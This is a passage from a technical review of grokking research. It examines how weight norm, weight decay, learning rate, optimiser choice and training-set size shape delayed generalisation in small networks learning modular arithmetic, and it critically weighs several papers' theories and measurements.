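The output-scale experiments partly fit the shell account if the shell's position depends on the output scale. When a constant factor halves the output, the network needs larger weights to give the same answers, so the critical norm rises and an initial norm that was too large may become suitable. *Position* (2025) similarly treats the size of the weights relative to the targets as the quantity that matters. On this view, shrinking the initial weights and enlarging the targets are two of several ways to remove the delay. The initial norm is still a useful control, but no norm is too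 large in itself. This revision also doesn't explain the runs in which the norm rises.

### Is there a shell at all?

*Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about Fort and Scherlis's original shell. Suppose a three-layer network has no biases and uses the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling all its weights multiplies its output by 2³ = 8. Dividing the output by 8 before converting it to probabilities cancels the change. If the learning rate is also multiplied by four, the doubled network trains exactly as the original does. A network with any initial norm can therefore be inside the zone, given the right output scale.

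The zone was also an unreliable guide to whether a network could learn. For LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, it extended from 1 to 18 times the standard initial norm, but above 1.8 times that norm the network did no better than guessing at any learning rate. These experiments concern curvature and early training rather than grokking, so they cast more doubt on the earlier research behind the shell than on the L-shaped and U-shaped loss curves. In one experiment, consistent with *Omnigrok*, a fully connected network with greatly enlarged weights and no regularisation fitted its training set perfectly, but its test accuracy stopped at 75 per cent, about ten points below that of the unscaled network.

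### Grokking while the norm is pushed up

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, kept the MNIST experiment and reversed the pull on the weights. The network again learned from 1,000 images, this time with initial weights eight times the standard size. An extra term in the loss rewarded a larger norm:

$$L'=L-\delta\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad \delta=2\times10^{-10}$$

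Adam enlarges small gradients, so the coefficient has a larger effect than its size suggests. With Adam's usual stabilising constant of 10⁻⁸, the outward push would be about four times as strong as the weight decay once the other gradients had vanished. The weight norm kept growing, and the network still generalised late.

The experiment is good evidence that a falling norm isn't necessary, but weaker evidence that the network was outside the shell. The loss is cross-entropy in the paper's text but squared error in its table of settings. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had to use weights 100 times the standard size to produce a delay with cross-entropy, so a network with weights eight times the standard size might still be inside the shell. Golechha also found the value of δ by a manual search and reports no test of how widely the result holds.

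Even the ordinary run in that paper, without the extra term, fits the formula poorly. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of only 2.7 in 100,000 steps, which would leave them at about three times the standard size. Yet the network generalised within that time.

Golechha proposes other measures that follow generalisation more closely, such as the share of nearly inactive units. They may be better indicators, but their correlation with generalisation doesn't make them causes either.

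### Other ways to measure size

The weight norm used so far is the Euclidean norm, which is only one measure of a network's size or complexity. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaced weight decay with either of two other penalties. The ℓ₁ penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and favours solutions with many zeros. The nuclear-norm penalty favours weight matrices built from a few simple patterns. An MLP trained on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the ℓ₁ penalty, its Euclidean norm increased even as it generalised.

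The choice of measure can matter. Suppose the true weights (a, b) are (1, 0), and the only training example requires 2a + b = 2. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.8, 0.4), which fits the example but is wrong. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1, 0), which is right.

Notsawo and colleagues studied a larger version with 100 unknowns, five of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. With an ℓ₁ penalty, training recovered the true values after a delay. With weight decay alone and large initial weights, the test error dropped abruptly as the norm fell but never approached zero, which they call "grokking without understanding". In that problem, entering a shell of small Euclidean norm produces a sudden improvement without real generalisation.

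This counterexample comes from a linear model with a single layer. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote the same unknowns as products of more than two layers of weights, large initial weights and a little weight decay did produce grokking. Depth changes which solutions gradient descent tends to find, so weight decay's failure in the single-layer model may not carry over to a Transformer.

Part of the delay formula also applies to other penalties. Under certain conditions, and for many kinds of penalty, the delay is provably inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is specific to weight decay, which shrinks larger weights faster. The ℓ₁ penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate, so the time to remove a weight is proportional to its size.

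### What remains of the norm as a cause

The Euclidean norm remains central in some later theory. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), a network with a little weight decay first moves quickly to a solution that fits its training data. It then drifts slowly among such solutions towards a smaller norm, on a timescale inversely proportional to the weight decay. *Omnigrok* describes a similar course, but here the fast phase ends at the solution of a lazy network and the slow phase leads to learned features. The two explanations may therefore describe the same process in networks with weight decay.

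*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and delayed generalisation as widespread but the causal link as unclear. A review from late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that controlling the initial norm can produce or remove grokking. Both can be right, because changing the initial norm also changes how lazy the network is. The evidence that the norm can be used to control grokking in many networks is stronger than the evidence that every network has to enter a fixed shell.

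Lazy training doesn't fully explain grokking either. In a one-layer Transformer trained with AdamW, Kumar and colleagues found that the network stopped behaving like its linear approximation well before it grokked. They therefore call the move from lazy to rich training a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for grokking. They also accept that weight decay can help a network learn features, since it keeps disturbing the weights. With an output scale of 0.5, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed a long delay in generalization, and raising the output scale to 1.4 brought the delay back. The weight decay at which grokking gives way to comprehension thus depends on the output scale, which was not varied in the 2022 phase diagrams.

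## What sets the edges of the band

The 2022 phase diagrams show where the borders lay for particular networks, but the effective theory published with them can't predict those positions. In September 2026, Pracher and colleagues derived borders from equations that include a learning rate and a weight decay. They start from a gap in the competition account, which doesn't explain the source of the error that remains after fitting.

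### The error that weight decay leaves

The derivation assumes that the network is trained by plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss, and that doubling every weight multiplies the network's output by a fixed factor. For an MLP with one hidden layer, ReLU units and no biases, that factor is four.

The main tool is the neural tangent kernel, a table with a row and a column for every output on every training example. Each entry measures how much a training step that raises one output also moves another. Each pattern of outputs has a strength k, an eigenvalue of the kernel, which is higher when the network's current features suit that pattern. The network learns strong patterns quickly and weak ones slowly. In lazy training the kernel stays fixed, so the strengths don't change.

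Weight decay shrinks the weights and therefore the outputs, which pulls every answer towards zero. The training loss pulls it back towards the target, at a rate that depends on k. In the two-layer MLP, the two pulls balance when the output still falls short of the target by

$$\text{missing fraction}=\frac{2\lambda}{k+2\lambda}$$

where λ is the weight decay, measured on the same scale as k. With λ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 falls short by about 2 per cent, and a pattern of strength 0.02 by half. Training accuracy can be perfect all the same.

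The error relative to the target is therefore largest in the patterns that the current features represent worst. In modular addition, the patterns a network needs in order to generalise are regular waves around the circle of numbers. A network that has memorised its training set may represent these waves only weakly.

### From error to features

If the kernel stayed fixed, the leftover error would have no further effect. In a real network it keeps pushing on the weights, and this changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues follow a single wave and make two main assumptions about it: it hardly mixes with other patterns, and correcting its output also raises its strength. The strength then changes according to

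$$\frac{dk}{dt}=2\lambda\left(\frac{c}{k+2\lambda}-k\right)$$

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and c combines the size of the target with how strongly the error feeds back into the kernel. The first term is growth driven by the error. The second is the shrinking caused by weight decay.

Weight decay both creates the error and shrinks the features, so it multiplies both terms. When weight decay is weak, halving it roughly halves the speed of the whole process, and the number of steps to generalisation is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

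Validation accuracy can jump even though the strength grows smoothly. The network gets an unseen sum right once the correct answer's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong answers. If this happens for many sums at about the same strength, accuracy rises sharply around that strength. The theory uses a single threshold in place of the separate strengths at which each sum's answer becomes correct.

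Suppose that c = 1, that the strength starts at 0.4, and that the network generalises when it reaches 0.8. Solving the equation for four values of weight decay gives:

| Weight decay | Strength at which growth stops | Time to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | Never |

Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the network generalise almost six times sooner. At 0.2 it generalises slightly later than at 0.1, because the strength has nearly stopped growing by the time it reaches 0.8. With weight decay above 0.225, the strength never reaches 0.8.

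### The four borders

A network must meet four conditions to generalise within its budget. The last column of the table shows where Pracher and colleagues placed each border for a grid of MLPs.

| Condition | Formula | Fitted position |
|---|---|---|
| There are enough steps | η > A/λ, where A is inversely proportional to the budget | A = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The useful features can grow far enough | λ < (c − k_g²)/(2k_g) | λ = 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
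| The network can fit its training set | λ ≤ k_fit(1 − g)/(2g) | λ = 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Training is stable | η < 2/(k_max + 2λ) | η = 18.9 at weak decay |

The first formula is an approximation for weak decay. In the second, k_g is the threshold strength for generalisation. In the third, k_fit is the strength of a typical pattern in the training data and g is the share of the target that the network must produce to answer correctly. If g is 90 per cent, for example, the weight decay can be at most one-eighteenth of k_fit. The fourth is a standard limit for gradient descent. Beyond it, each step overshoots by more than the previous error, so the error grows.

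On a map with logarithmic axes, the first border is a diagonal line. The two limits on weight decay don't depend on the learning rate, and the stability limit hardly depends on weight decay as long as decay is weak. Networks that miss only the first condition memorise, as do networks between the second and third borders, which can fit their training set but can't develop strong enough features. More training would help only the first group.

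The theory has no formula for the border between comprehension and grokking. Pracher and colleagues label a run "grokking" if training and validation accuracy both end above 90 per cent, however short the delay, so their grokking region corresponds to the whole Goldilocks zone. They call a run "forgetting" if it fits the training set and then loses that fit. One such run reached 94.8 per cent training accuracy and ended at 20.4 per cent. Under the 2022 rules it would probably have counted as memorisation.

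### Tests on two grids

The MLP grid combined 84 learning rates with 90 values of weight decay, giving 7,560 networks. Each had 256 hidden units and was trained on 368 of the 529 sums in addition modulo 23, for up to 24,000 updates. The results had the expected layout, with a broad area of memorisation where the learning rate and weight decay were both low, a diagonal border between it and the grokking region, and failure at strong decay or high learning rates. Among the runs that generalised, the step at which validation accuracy first reached 10 per cent was proportional to 1/(ηλ), as predicted.

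All the networks started from the same weights and used the same training set, so the grid doesn't show how much the borders vary between seeds.

Pracher and colleagues took the shape of each curve on the map from the theory but fitted its position to the borders they had observed, so the curves are a weaker test of the theory than they may seem. Even the shape is only roughly right for the diagonal border. On logarithmic axes, the observed border had a slope of −1.17, compared with −0.90 for the fitted curve and −1 for exact inverse proportion. They also had to multiply the predicted learning rates by about 25 to match the border.

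The limit on feature growth is the only one that was not fitted separately. It was calculated from the values that gave the best diagonal curve, and it came out at 7.0 × 10⁻⁴. This is also the highest weight decay included in the fit, so the data may show only that the limit is no lower than that.

The fitted strengths can't be taken literally either. They imply that a useful feature grows by only 0.03 per cent, from 0.9282 to 0.9285, between the end of fitting and generalisation. By the stability formula, a feature that strong would make training unstable at any learning rate above about 2.2, yet one of the example grokking networks was trained at 2.36. Pracher and colleagues call these numbers effective coordinates and say they don't measure how much the features grow. The fit tests how the border depends on the two settings.

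The second grid contained 1,890 one-block Transformers, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decay values, trained on the same sums for up to 60,000 updates. The theory's assumptions don't hold for these networks, because attention, biases, normalisation layers and skip connections break the fixed relation between the size of the weights and the size of the output. An error that remains after fitting can still change the kernel in any network with smooth outputs, but the theory no longer gives the strength of weight decay's effect.

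The map still looked similar, and the border between memorisation and grokking followed η = A/λ closely. Pracher and colleagues fitted only this border for the Transformer, so the other three formulas remain untested on that model.

Multiplying A by the budget puts the two grids on a common scale. The result is the value that ηλ times the number of steps had to reach for a network to generalise, about 2.6 for the MLPs and 1.0 for the Transformers. Weight decay alone would then shrink the MLPs' weights by a factor of 14 and the Transformers' by a factor of 2.7.

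### What the timing can't show

The 1/(ηλ) scaling does not by itself support the claim about features. Models with fixed features, such as ridge regression, can produce the same scaling, as Pracher and colleagues point out. The norm-based formula in *Omnigrok* also contains 1/(ηλ), but it describes shrinking weights rather than growing features.

Direct measurements of the kernel are better evidence. In an MLP trained on half of the sums modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel sharpened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

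The evidence also includes an intervention on 40 pairs of networks. The networks in each pair had the same initial weights and training data, but for the first 3,000 updates one received an extra penalty that pushed its kernel towards that of a separately trained teacher network. Both then trained in the same way. The penalised networks reached 50 per cent validation accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

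This supports the view that early changes in features affect when a network generalises. But the penalty also gives the network information about how the answers are related, which an ordinary network would have to learn on its own. The experiment doesn't show that leftover error normally causes the features to grow.

### The band in a Transformer trained with AdamW

Both grids used plain gradient descent, whereas most grokking experiments with Transformers use AdamW. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) used AdamW to train a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 97 with different amounts of weight decay. The model had a width of 128 and four attention heads, and it trained on half of the addition table at a learning rate of 0.001. They ran ten seeds at each weight decay value and counted a run as grokked when validation accuracy passed 99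 per cent.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step | Normalised delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

The band appears to be complete, running from 0.1 to 1.0, but its lower end probably depends on when the runs stopped. Truong and colleagues report that runs at 0.001 and 0.01 had not grokked within 15,000 steps, and the average run at 0.1 needed 12,700. If grokking time scales inversely with the value, runs at 0.01 would need more than 100,000 steps.

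The Goldilocks zone account attributes the failures to the lack of a gap between the weight norm at memorisation and the norm afterwards. But the norms at a weight decay of 0.01 look more like those of a network still on its way to grokking. The squared norm fell by 19 per cent, from 14,686 to 11,877, while weight decay alone would have cut it by about 25 per cent in that time. Weight decay alone would need roughly 100,000 steps to bring the squared norm down to 1,942, the level in the runs that grokked at a weight decay of 0.1.

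The upper end has a different cause. At a weight decay of 2.0 the networks could fit the training set, but only three generalised, and those took more than 20 times as many steps as at 1.0. At 5.0 the networks never fitted the training set. This sequence resembles the one Pracher and colleagues predict, in which generalisation slows near a limit, then becomes impossible, and then fitting fails too. The resemblance is only qualitative, since their formulas don't cover AdamW.

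### How approximate the delay law is

Truong and colleagues propose a law for the delay between fitting and generalising. It has the same form as the logarithmic formula in *Omnigrok*, but uses norms measured during the run:

$$\text{delay}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

V is the squared weight norm, measured first when the network has memorised its training set and again after it has grokked. The law was tested by multiplying each delay by the weight decay and dividing the result by the logarithm. If the law were exact, this normalised delay would be the same in every row of the table. Instead, it falls by about 30 per cent, from 625 to 434, as the weight decay increases tenfold.

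If the weights only shrank, the value would be 500, because weight decay shrinks the squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ per step and 1/(2η) is 500 at this learning rate. The measured values are within about 25 per cent of that, so the law describes the shrinking reasonably well. But predicting with it requires the norm after grokking, which nobody knows in advance. When Truong and colleagues estimated that norm from the first steps after memorisation, their predictions were off by 35 per cent on average over 60 seeds.

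They conclude that the full formula predicts the delay better than weight decay alone, but their averages for the sweep don't support this. Multiplying the delay by the weight decay, without the logarithm, gives about 1,210, 1,260, 1,070 and 990, which vary less than the normalised delay does. The norm ratio was more useful when they changed the modulus, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays over 49 runs.

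The law is least accurate at a weight decay of 2.0. The squared norm there averaged about 600 both at memorisation and afterwards, so the logarithm is close to zero and the law predicts almost no delay, but the three runs that grokked took about 44,000 steps. This also contradicts the same paper's theorem that a delay is impossible unless the norm falls.

The 1/(ηλ) scaling fits the two grids trained by plain gradient descent well, but elsewhere it is a rough guide. Under this scaling, reducing the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have made grokking take 20 times as long. It took about 120 times as long, with the average rising from 840 steps to 100,350, and one of the five runs at the lowest rate didn't grok. Kataria's power law for MLPs departs from the scaling in the opposite direction, with an exponent of −0.50 instead of −1.

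The band's position also depends on the optimiser. In one comparison, AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0 grokked in all five runs. Plain gradient descent on small batches failed in all five, because weight decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network had learned anything. AdamW rescales its gradient steps, so it can still fit the data at a weight decay that is too strong for plain gradient descent. The range from 0.1 to 1.0 therefore does not apply to every optimiser.

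### A sweep with two and three tasks

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, allowed much more time at weak weight decay, with budgets ranging from 30,000 steps at the strongest decay to 250,000 at the weakest. A two-layer Transformer with about 303,000 parameters learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together. The two tasks shared every layer except the output layer. Training used AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and half of the possible input pairs. The table shows how long addition took, averaged over three seeds.

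| Weight decay | Steps until addition reached 90% test accuracy | Steps × weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | Did not generalise | – |

Between weight decays of 0.1 and 0.5, the product in the last column changes by only about 20 per cent, so inverse scaling holds fairly well. Doubling the weight decay from 0.5 to 1.0 shortens the time much less than inverse scaling predicts. This might be an early sign of the slowing expected near the upper edge of the band, but the sweep stops at 1.0, before reaching that edge.

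The times are about five to eight times as long as those of Truong and colleagues at the same weight decays. In 98,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1, weights that only shrank would become about 18,000 times smaller. No network would still work after that, so the training data must have kept the weights from shrinking freely for most of the run. A formula that assumes free shrinking can't explain such a delay. A slow process in which weight decay and the data stay nearly in balance, as in the theory of Pracher and colleagues, fits better.

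The runs at a weight decay of 0.1 also show that the border with memorisation can depend on when training stops. On average they generalised just before step 100,000, where Liu and colleagues stopped their runs in 2022, so the seed could have decided whether a run counted as memorisation. When Xu added a third task, predicting x² + y² modulo 97, addition took between 149,200 and 227,500 steps at the same weight decay. All three runs would have counted as memorisation under the 2022 limit.

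### Which edges move

The border with memorisation therefore depends largely on how long training runs. If the number of steps needed to generalise is proportional to 1/(ηλ), doubling the training budget at a fixed learning rate halves the lowest weight decay at which a network generalises before training ends.

The strong-decay border should stay nearly still, because a longer run can't push features past the point where their growth stops. It moves slightly when training time is short. In the worked example above, a network trained for 5 units of time generalises at weight decays from about 0.06 to 0.21. With 10 units, the range is about 0.024 to just under 0.225. Further training would keep lowering the bottom of the range, but the top could never pass 0.225.

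No published sweep seems to have tested this directly by training the same strong-decay runs for many times longer. The runs at a weight decay of 2.0 would be good candidates, since three grokked late and others might have grokked with more training.

The theory also doesn't reproduce every feature of the 2022 diagrams. Pracher and colleagues change the learning rate of the whole network, so lowering it delays everything and leads to memorisation, whereas Liu and colleagues changed only the decoder's rate. In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, a slower decoder led to comprehension. A theory with a single learning rate doesn't include the competition between embeddings and decoder, so it explains the time limit and the harm done by strong decay better than the benefit of a slow decoder.

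### A model without a weak-decay edge

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model in which grokking needs no weight decay. Each example belongs to one of two classes. One useful feature determines the class exactly but is very faint, and hundreds of others are noise. The model gives each noise feature an ordinary weight, but the useful feature's weight is the product of two numbers.

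The delay occurs because the weight on the useful feature is a product of two numbers. When both are small, each changes slowly, so the weight grows in proportion to its current size. The noise weights adapt quickly and soon produce most of the right answers on the training set. One experiment had 400 examples but only 360 noise features, too few to fit every example exactly. The remaining error kept the useful feature's weight growing until that feature determined most of the answers.

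Weight decay limits how far this growth can go. Let ε be the size of the useful feature, d the number of noise features and n the number of examples. The useful feature ends up supplying a share 1 − β of the answer, where

$$\beta=\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\,(1-d/n)}$$

or nothing at all if β is 1 or more. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the share has to exceed about 0.83 for the model to reach 95 per cent test accuracy, so β must stay below 0.17. For ε = 0.01, this means a weight decay below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. In the experiments, the model grokked without weight decay and with a value below the limit. At 10⁻³ it never reached the target.

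Below the limit, more weight decay makes the delay longer, the opposite of what the 1/(ηλ) rule predicts. If the useful feature starts with a share of 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 units of time without weight decay, 3,900 with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, and 5,400 with 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Gning and Dohmatob conclude that weight decay affects the delay and the attainable accuracy but "does not dictate whether grokking occurs". By their formulas, this holds only when weight decay is below the limit. Above it, the model misses the accuracy target and so doesn't grok in their sense. Their theory therefore still has a strong-decay edge, though it has no weak-decay edge. The strong-decay edge arises for much the same reason as in the theory of Pracher and colleagues, because weight decay keeps the useful feature weaker than correct answers on new data require.

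The disagreement about weak weight decay arises because the leftover error can have different sources. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the noise features can't fit the data completely, so some error remains even without weight decay. When noise features outnumber examples, the model can memorise everything, and Gning and Dohmatob find that it then ends at chance on new data. Transformers trained on modular addition can easily memorise their data, so weight decay is a more plausible source of their error. But it can't be the only source, because Power and colleagues' million-step Transformer generalised without weight decay.

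## Whether the training data, more than the settings, decides

Each of the weight-decay sweeps described so far used a single training set. Truong and colleagues, for example, always trained on half of the addition table, so their results can't show whether the same band of settings would exist with more or less data. A rival view is that the data and the network's architecture determine whether grokking can happen, and the settings determine only whether it happens in a particular run. Tian and colleagues stated this view most strongly in 2026, but part of the argument dates from 2023.

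### Why memorisation becomes more expensive

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of circuit, which are mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into answers. A memorising circuit stores each training sum separately, while a generalising circuit applies the rule. Either can answer the whole training set correctly, so training accuracy can't explain why one replaces the other.

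Varma and colleagues explain grokking through weight decay. Once the network gets every training answer right, raising the scores (logits) for those answers still reduces the loss, but higher logits usually take larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. The more efficient circuit gains more from growing and loses less to weight decay, so it ends up stronger. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

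A larger training set increases the weight needed by the memorising circuit, which has to store each extra sum, but not by the generalising circuit, which already covers them. Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce a certain logit, whatever the training set, while the memorising circuit needs 20 with 1,000 sums and 40 with 2,000. The two circuits need the same norm at around 1,500 sums, which is the critical data size. Below that size, memorisation needs less norm, and further training shouldn't lead to generalisation.

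Varma and colleagues predict that the critical training-set size is the same at any weight decay above zero, because weight decay acts on the memorising and generalising circuits alike. The time to generalise may still vary with weight decay.

One test of this idea used one-layer Transformers learning addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. As the training set grew, networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logit, while networks that had generalised needed about the same norm at every training set size. The norms varied a lot between random seeds, so the critical training set size probably varies between runs too.

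### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also implies that a network can lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call "ungrokking". Test accuracy shifted from high to low within a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different weight decays almost coincided, as predicted.

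Liu and colleagues' effective theory of embeddings doesn't predict ungrokking. Embeddings on a line satisfy every parallelogram equation, and a smaller training set only removes some of those equations. The effective loss therefore stays at zero, and nothing moves the embeddings off the line. Circuit efficiency gives a reason for the structure to decay, so it is the better theory on this point.

Near the critical size, the two circuits may end up about equally strong. Test accuracy would then rise late but only to a middling level, which Varma and colleagues call "semi-grokking". They looked for it in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, and at least six showed it.

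That is a small number, and they suspect that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalised fully with more training. In one run on 1,532 sums (12 per cent of the table), test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 per cent. Even with a budget of 5 million steps, fifty times the 2022 limit, this run would have counted as memorisation.

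The critical size depends on the network's initial weights as well as on the data and architecture. Some networks that had already grokked kept a test accuracy of about 70 per cent with 800 to 1,000 sums, whereas a network that started from random weights reached that level with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

Later measurements suggest a cleaner threshold, but probably of a different kind. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), a network trained on the critical amount of data memorised its training set within 500 steps and generalised at about 3,500. With more data it generalised at around 500 steps, and with less it only memorised. Varma and colleagues' borderline cases took far longer than 3,500 steps to generalise, so some of the networks that failed with slightly less than the critical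 amount of data may have needed more time.

### What a generalising circuit looks like

Varma and colleagues could separate the two circuits because an earlier paper had worked out the generalising one. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues took apart a one-layer Transformer trained on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1. The network places each number on several circles, at the angle 2πka/113 for the number a and a frequency k. It combines the angles of a and b by trigonometric identities, then scores each possible answer c by

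$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every wave peaks at the right answer, but a single wave is nearly as high at some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the waves separates it from the right answer. The network used five frequencies. Removing them from its output reduced its performance to chance or worse, while removing all the others lowered its loss.

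Identifying this circuit let Nanda and colleagues follow it through training. The network memorised the training data until about step 1,400, then built the circuit until step 9,400 while the test loss stayed flat. It lost its memorised answers over the next 4,600 steps, and test accuracy did not jump until then. This sequence is consistent with one circuit gradually replacing another.

They then varied the amount of training data while keeping the weight decay at 1. Networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the table didn't generalise within 40,000 steps, those trained on 30 to 50 per cent grokked, and those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised at once. Changing only the amount of data moved the network from memorisation through grokking to comprehension, much as slowing the decoder did in the 2022 diagrams.

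The best support for the rival view, that the training data matters more than the settings, comes from a larger addition table. Networks trained on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 401 generalised immediately at all six weight decays tried, from 0.3 to 8, so changing the weight decay did not restore the delay before generalisation. Networks trained on 20 per cent also generalised immediately, while those trained on 5 or 10 per cent memorised the sums and never generalised. Grokking may occur between 10 and 20 per cent.

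A result from a smaller table suggests that the settings can decide. With modulus 53, the networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but grokked at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a small table is easy to memorise, so it takes stronger weight decay to favour the generalising solution. In Varma and colleagues' theory this can't be the reason, because the strength of weight decay cancels out. The stronger decay may just have made the networks generalise sooner, before training ended.

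### Two regions of low loss

Tian and colleagues argue from geometry instead of circuits. For a dataset D and a small threshold ε, they define the low-loss region as

$$S(D)=\{\theta : \mathcal{L}(\theta,D)\le\varepsilon\}$$

A dataset D defines a region of weight space, the set of all weights θ at which the network's loss on D is at most ε. The training set defines one such region and the validation set another. Networks that generalise lie where the two overlap, and networks that memorise lie in the rest of the training set's region. The learning rate and weight decay affect only the path that training takes, not the regions themselves.

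In memorisation, a run enters the training region outside the overlap and stays there. In grokking, it starts the same way but later moves into the overlap. In comprehension, it goes more or less straight to the overlap, and in confusion it never reaches the training region. If the two regions are well aligned, almost nothing lies outside the overlap, so neither memorisation nor grokking can occur at any setting.

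| | Regions misaligned | Regions aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data for the task | Comprehension, confusion, memorisation | Comprehension, confusion |
| Enough data for the task | All four phases | Comprehension, confusion |

The upper row is odd, since a network that reaches comprehension must have had enough data to learn the task.

In Tian and colleagues' grokking run, the loss remaining after fitting kept the network's weights moving and fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002. But the loss doesn't have to fall. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using weight decay and updates of fixed length. Over a long stretch of training, accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90 per cent while the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. So a network's weights can move a long way through a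 low-loss region while the loss stays nearly constant, and the optimiser's settings can drive that movement.

### The phase diagrams as the data grow

To change the amount of data without changing the rule, Tian and colleagues computed x^y modulo 1997 and kept only the pairs in which x and y were both below a limit n. Raising n from 97 to 1997 adds pairs and keeps the old ones. They swept the learning rate and weight decay for each value of n.

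As the tables grew, fewer settings in the grid led to memorisation, and comprehension appeared and became more common. With the largest table, no setting led to memorisation. This result is more general than the one for addition modulo 401, where only the weight decay varied.

None of the diagrams in this main series contains a grokking cell, even though the paper is about the cause of grokking. Tian and colleagues explain that grokking needs enough data to learn the task but too little to align the two regions. On a hard task, the regions may align before the dataset is large enough for learning, in which case no dataset size allows grokking.

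Tian and colleagues tested this explanation by making the task easier, reducing the modulus from 1997 to 997. Grokking cells appeared at limits of 197, 397 and 597. They also appeared at intermediate sizes when the modulus grew along with the table. One prediction based on the explanation was therefore correct, although the researchers have no measure of how much information a task requires.

Tian and colleagues infer the alignment from the phase diagrams. As a separate check, they trained networks to lower the training loss and raise the validation loss at the same time. With n = 97, the networks easily reached nearly perfect training accuracy with almost no validation accuracy. As n grew, both accuracies fell, and at n = 1997 both were close to zero. The team acknowledges that the larger tables may simply have been harder to fit. The evidence that memorisation disappears is strong within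 the range they swept, but the evidence for the geometric explanation is weaker.

### Mirror images in the training set

The symmetric split changes which sums are in the training set but hardly changes how many there are. Tian and colleagues kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split, with 4,705 of the 9,409 sums modulo 97 on one side and 4,704 on the other. Their Transformer grokked with the usual random half, but with the symmetric half and the same settings, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs.

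The two training sets are equal in size but not in information, because a + b and b + a have the same answer. If a random training set contains a share p of the ordered pairs, it misses both versions of a given pair with probability (1 − p)², so the share of unordered pairs it covers is about

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

A random half of the data covers 75 per cent of the unordered pairs, or about 3,540 of 4,753. A symmetric half covers only 50 per cent, or about 2,380, because it includes both orders of every pair it covers.

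A random split also makes the validation set easier. Half of the validation sums have their mirror image (b + a for a + b) in the training set, so a network could get those right by memorising its training data and learning only that order doesn't matter. In a symmetric split, it couldn't get any validation sum right this way.

Learning that the order of the inputs doesn't matter seems to be part of grokking. According to *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), ordinary networks don't treat a + b and b + a alike until they grok, and a penalty for treating them differently speeds up generalisation. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that networks learn symmetry after memorising the training data and before their embeddings become ordered.

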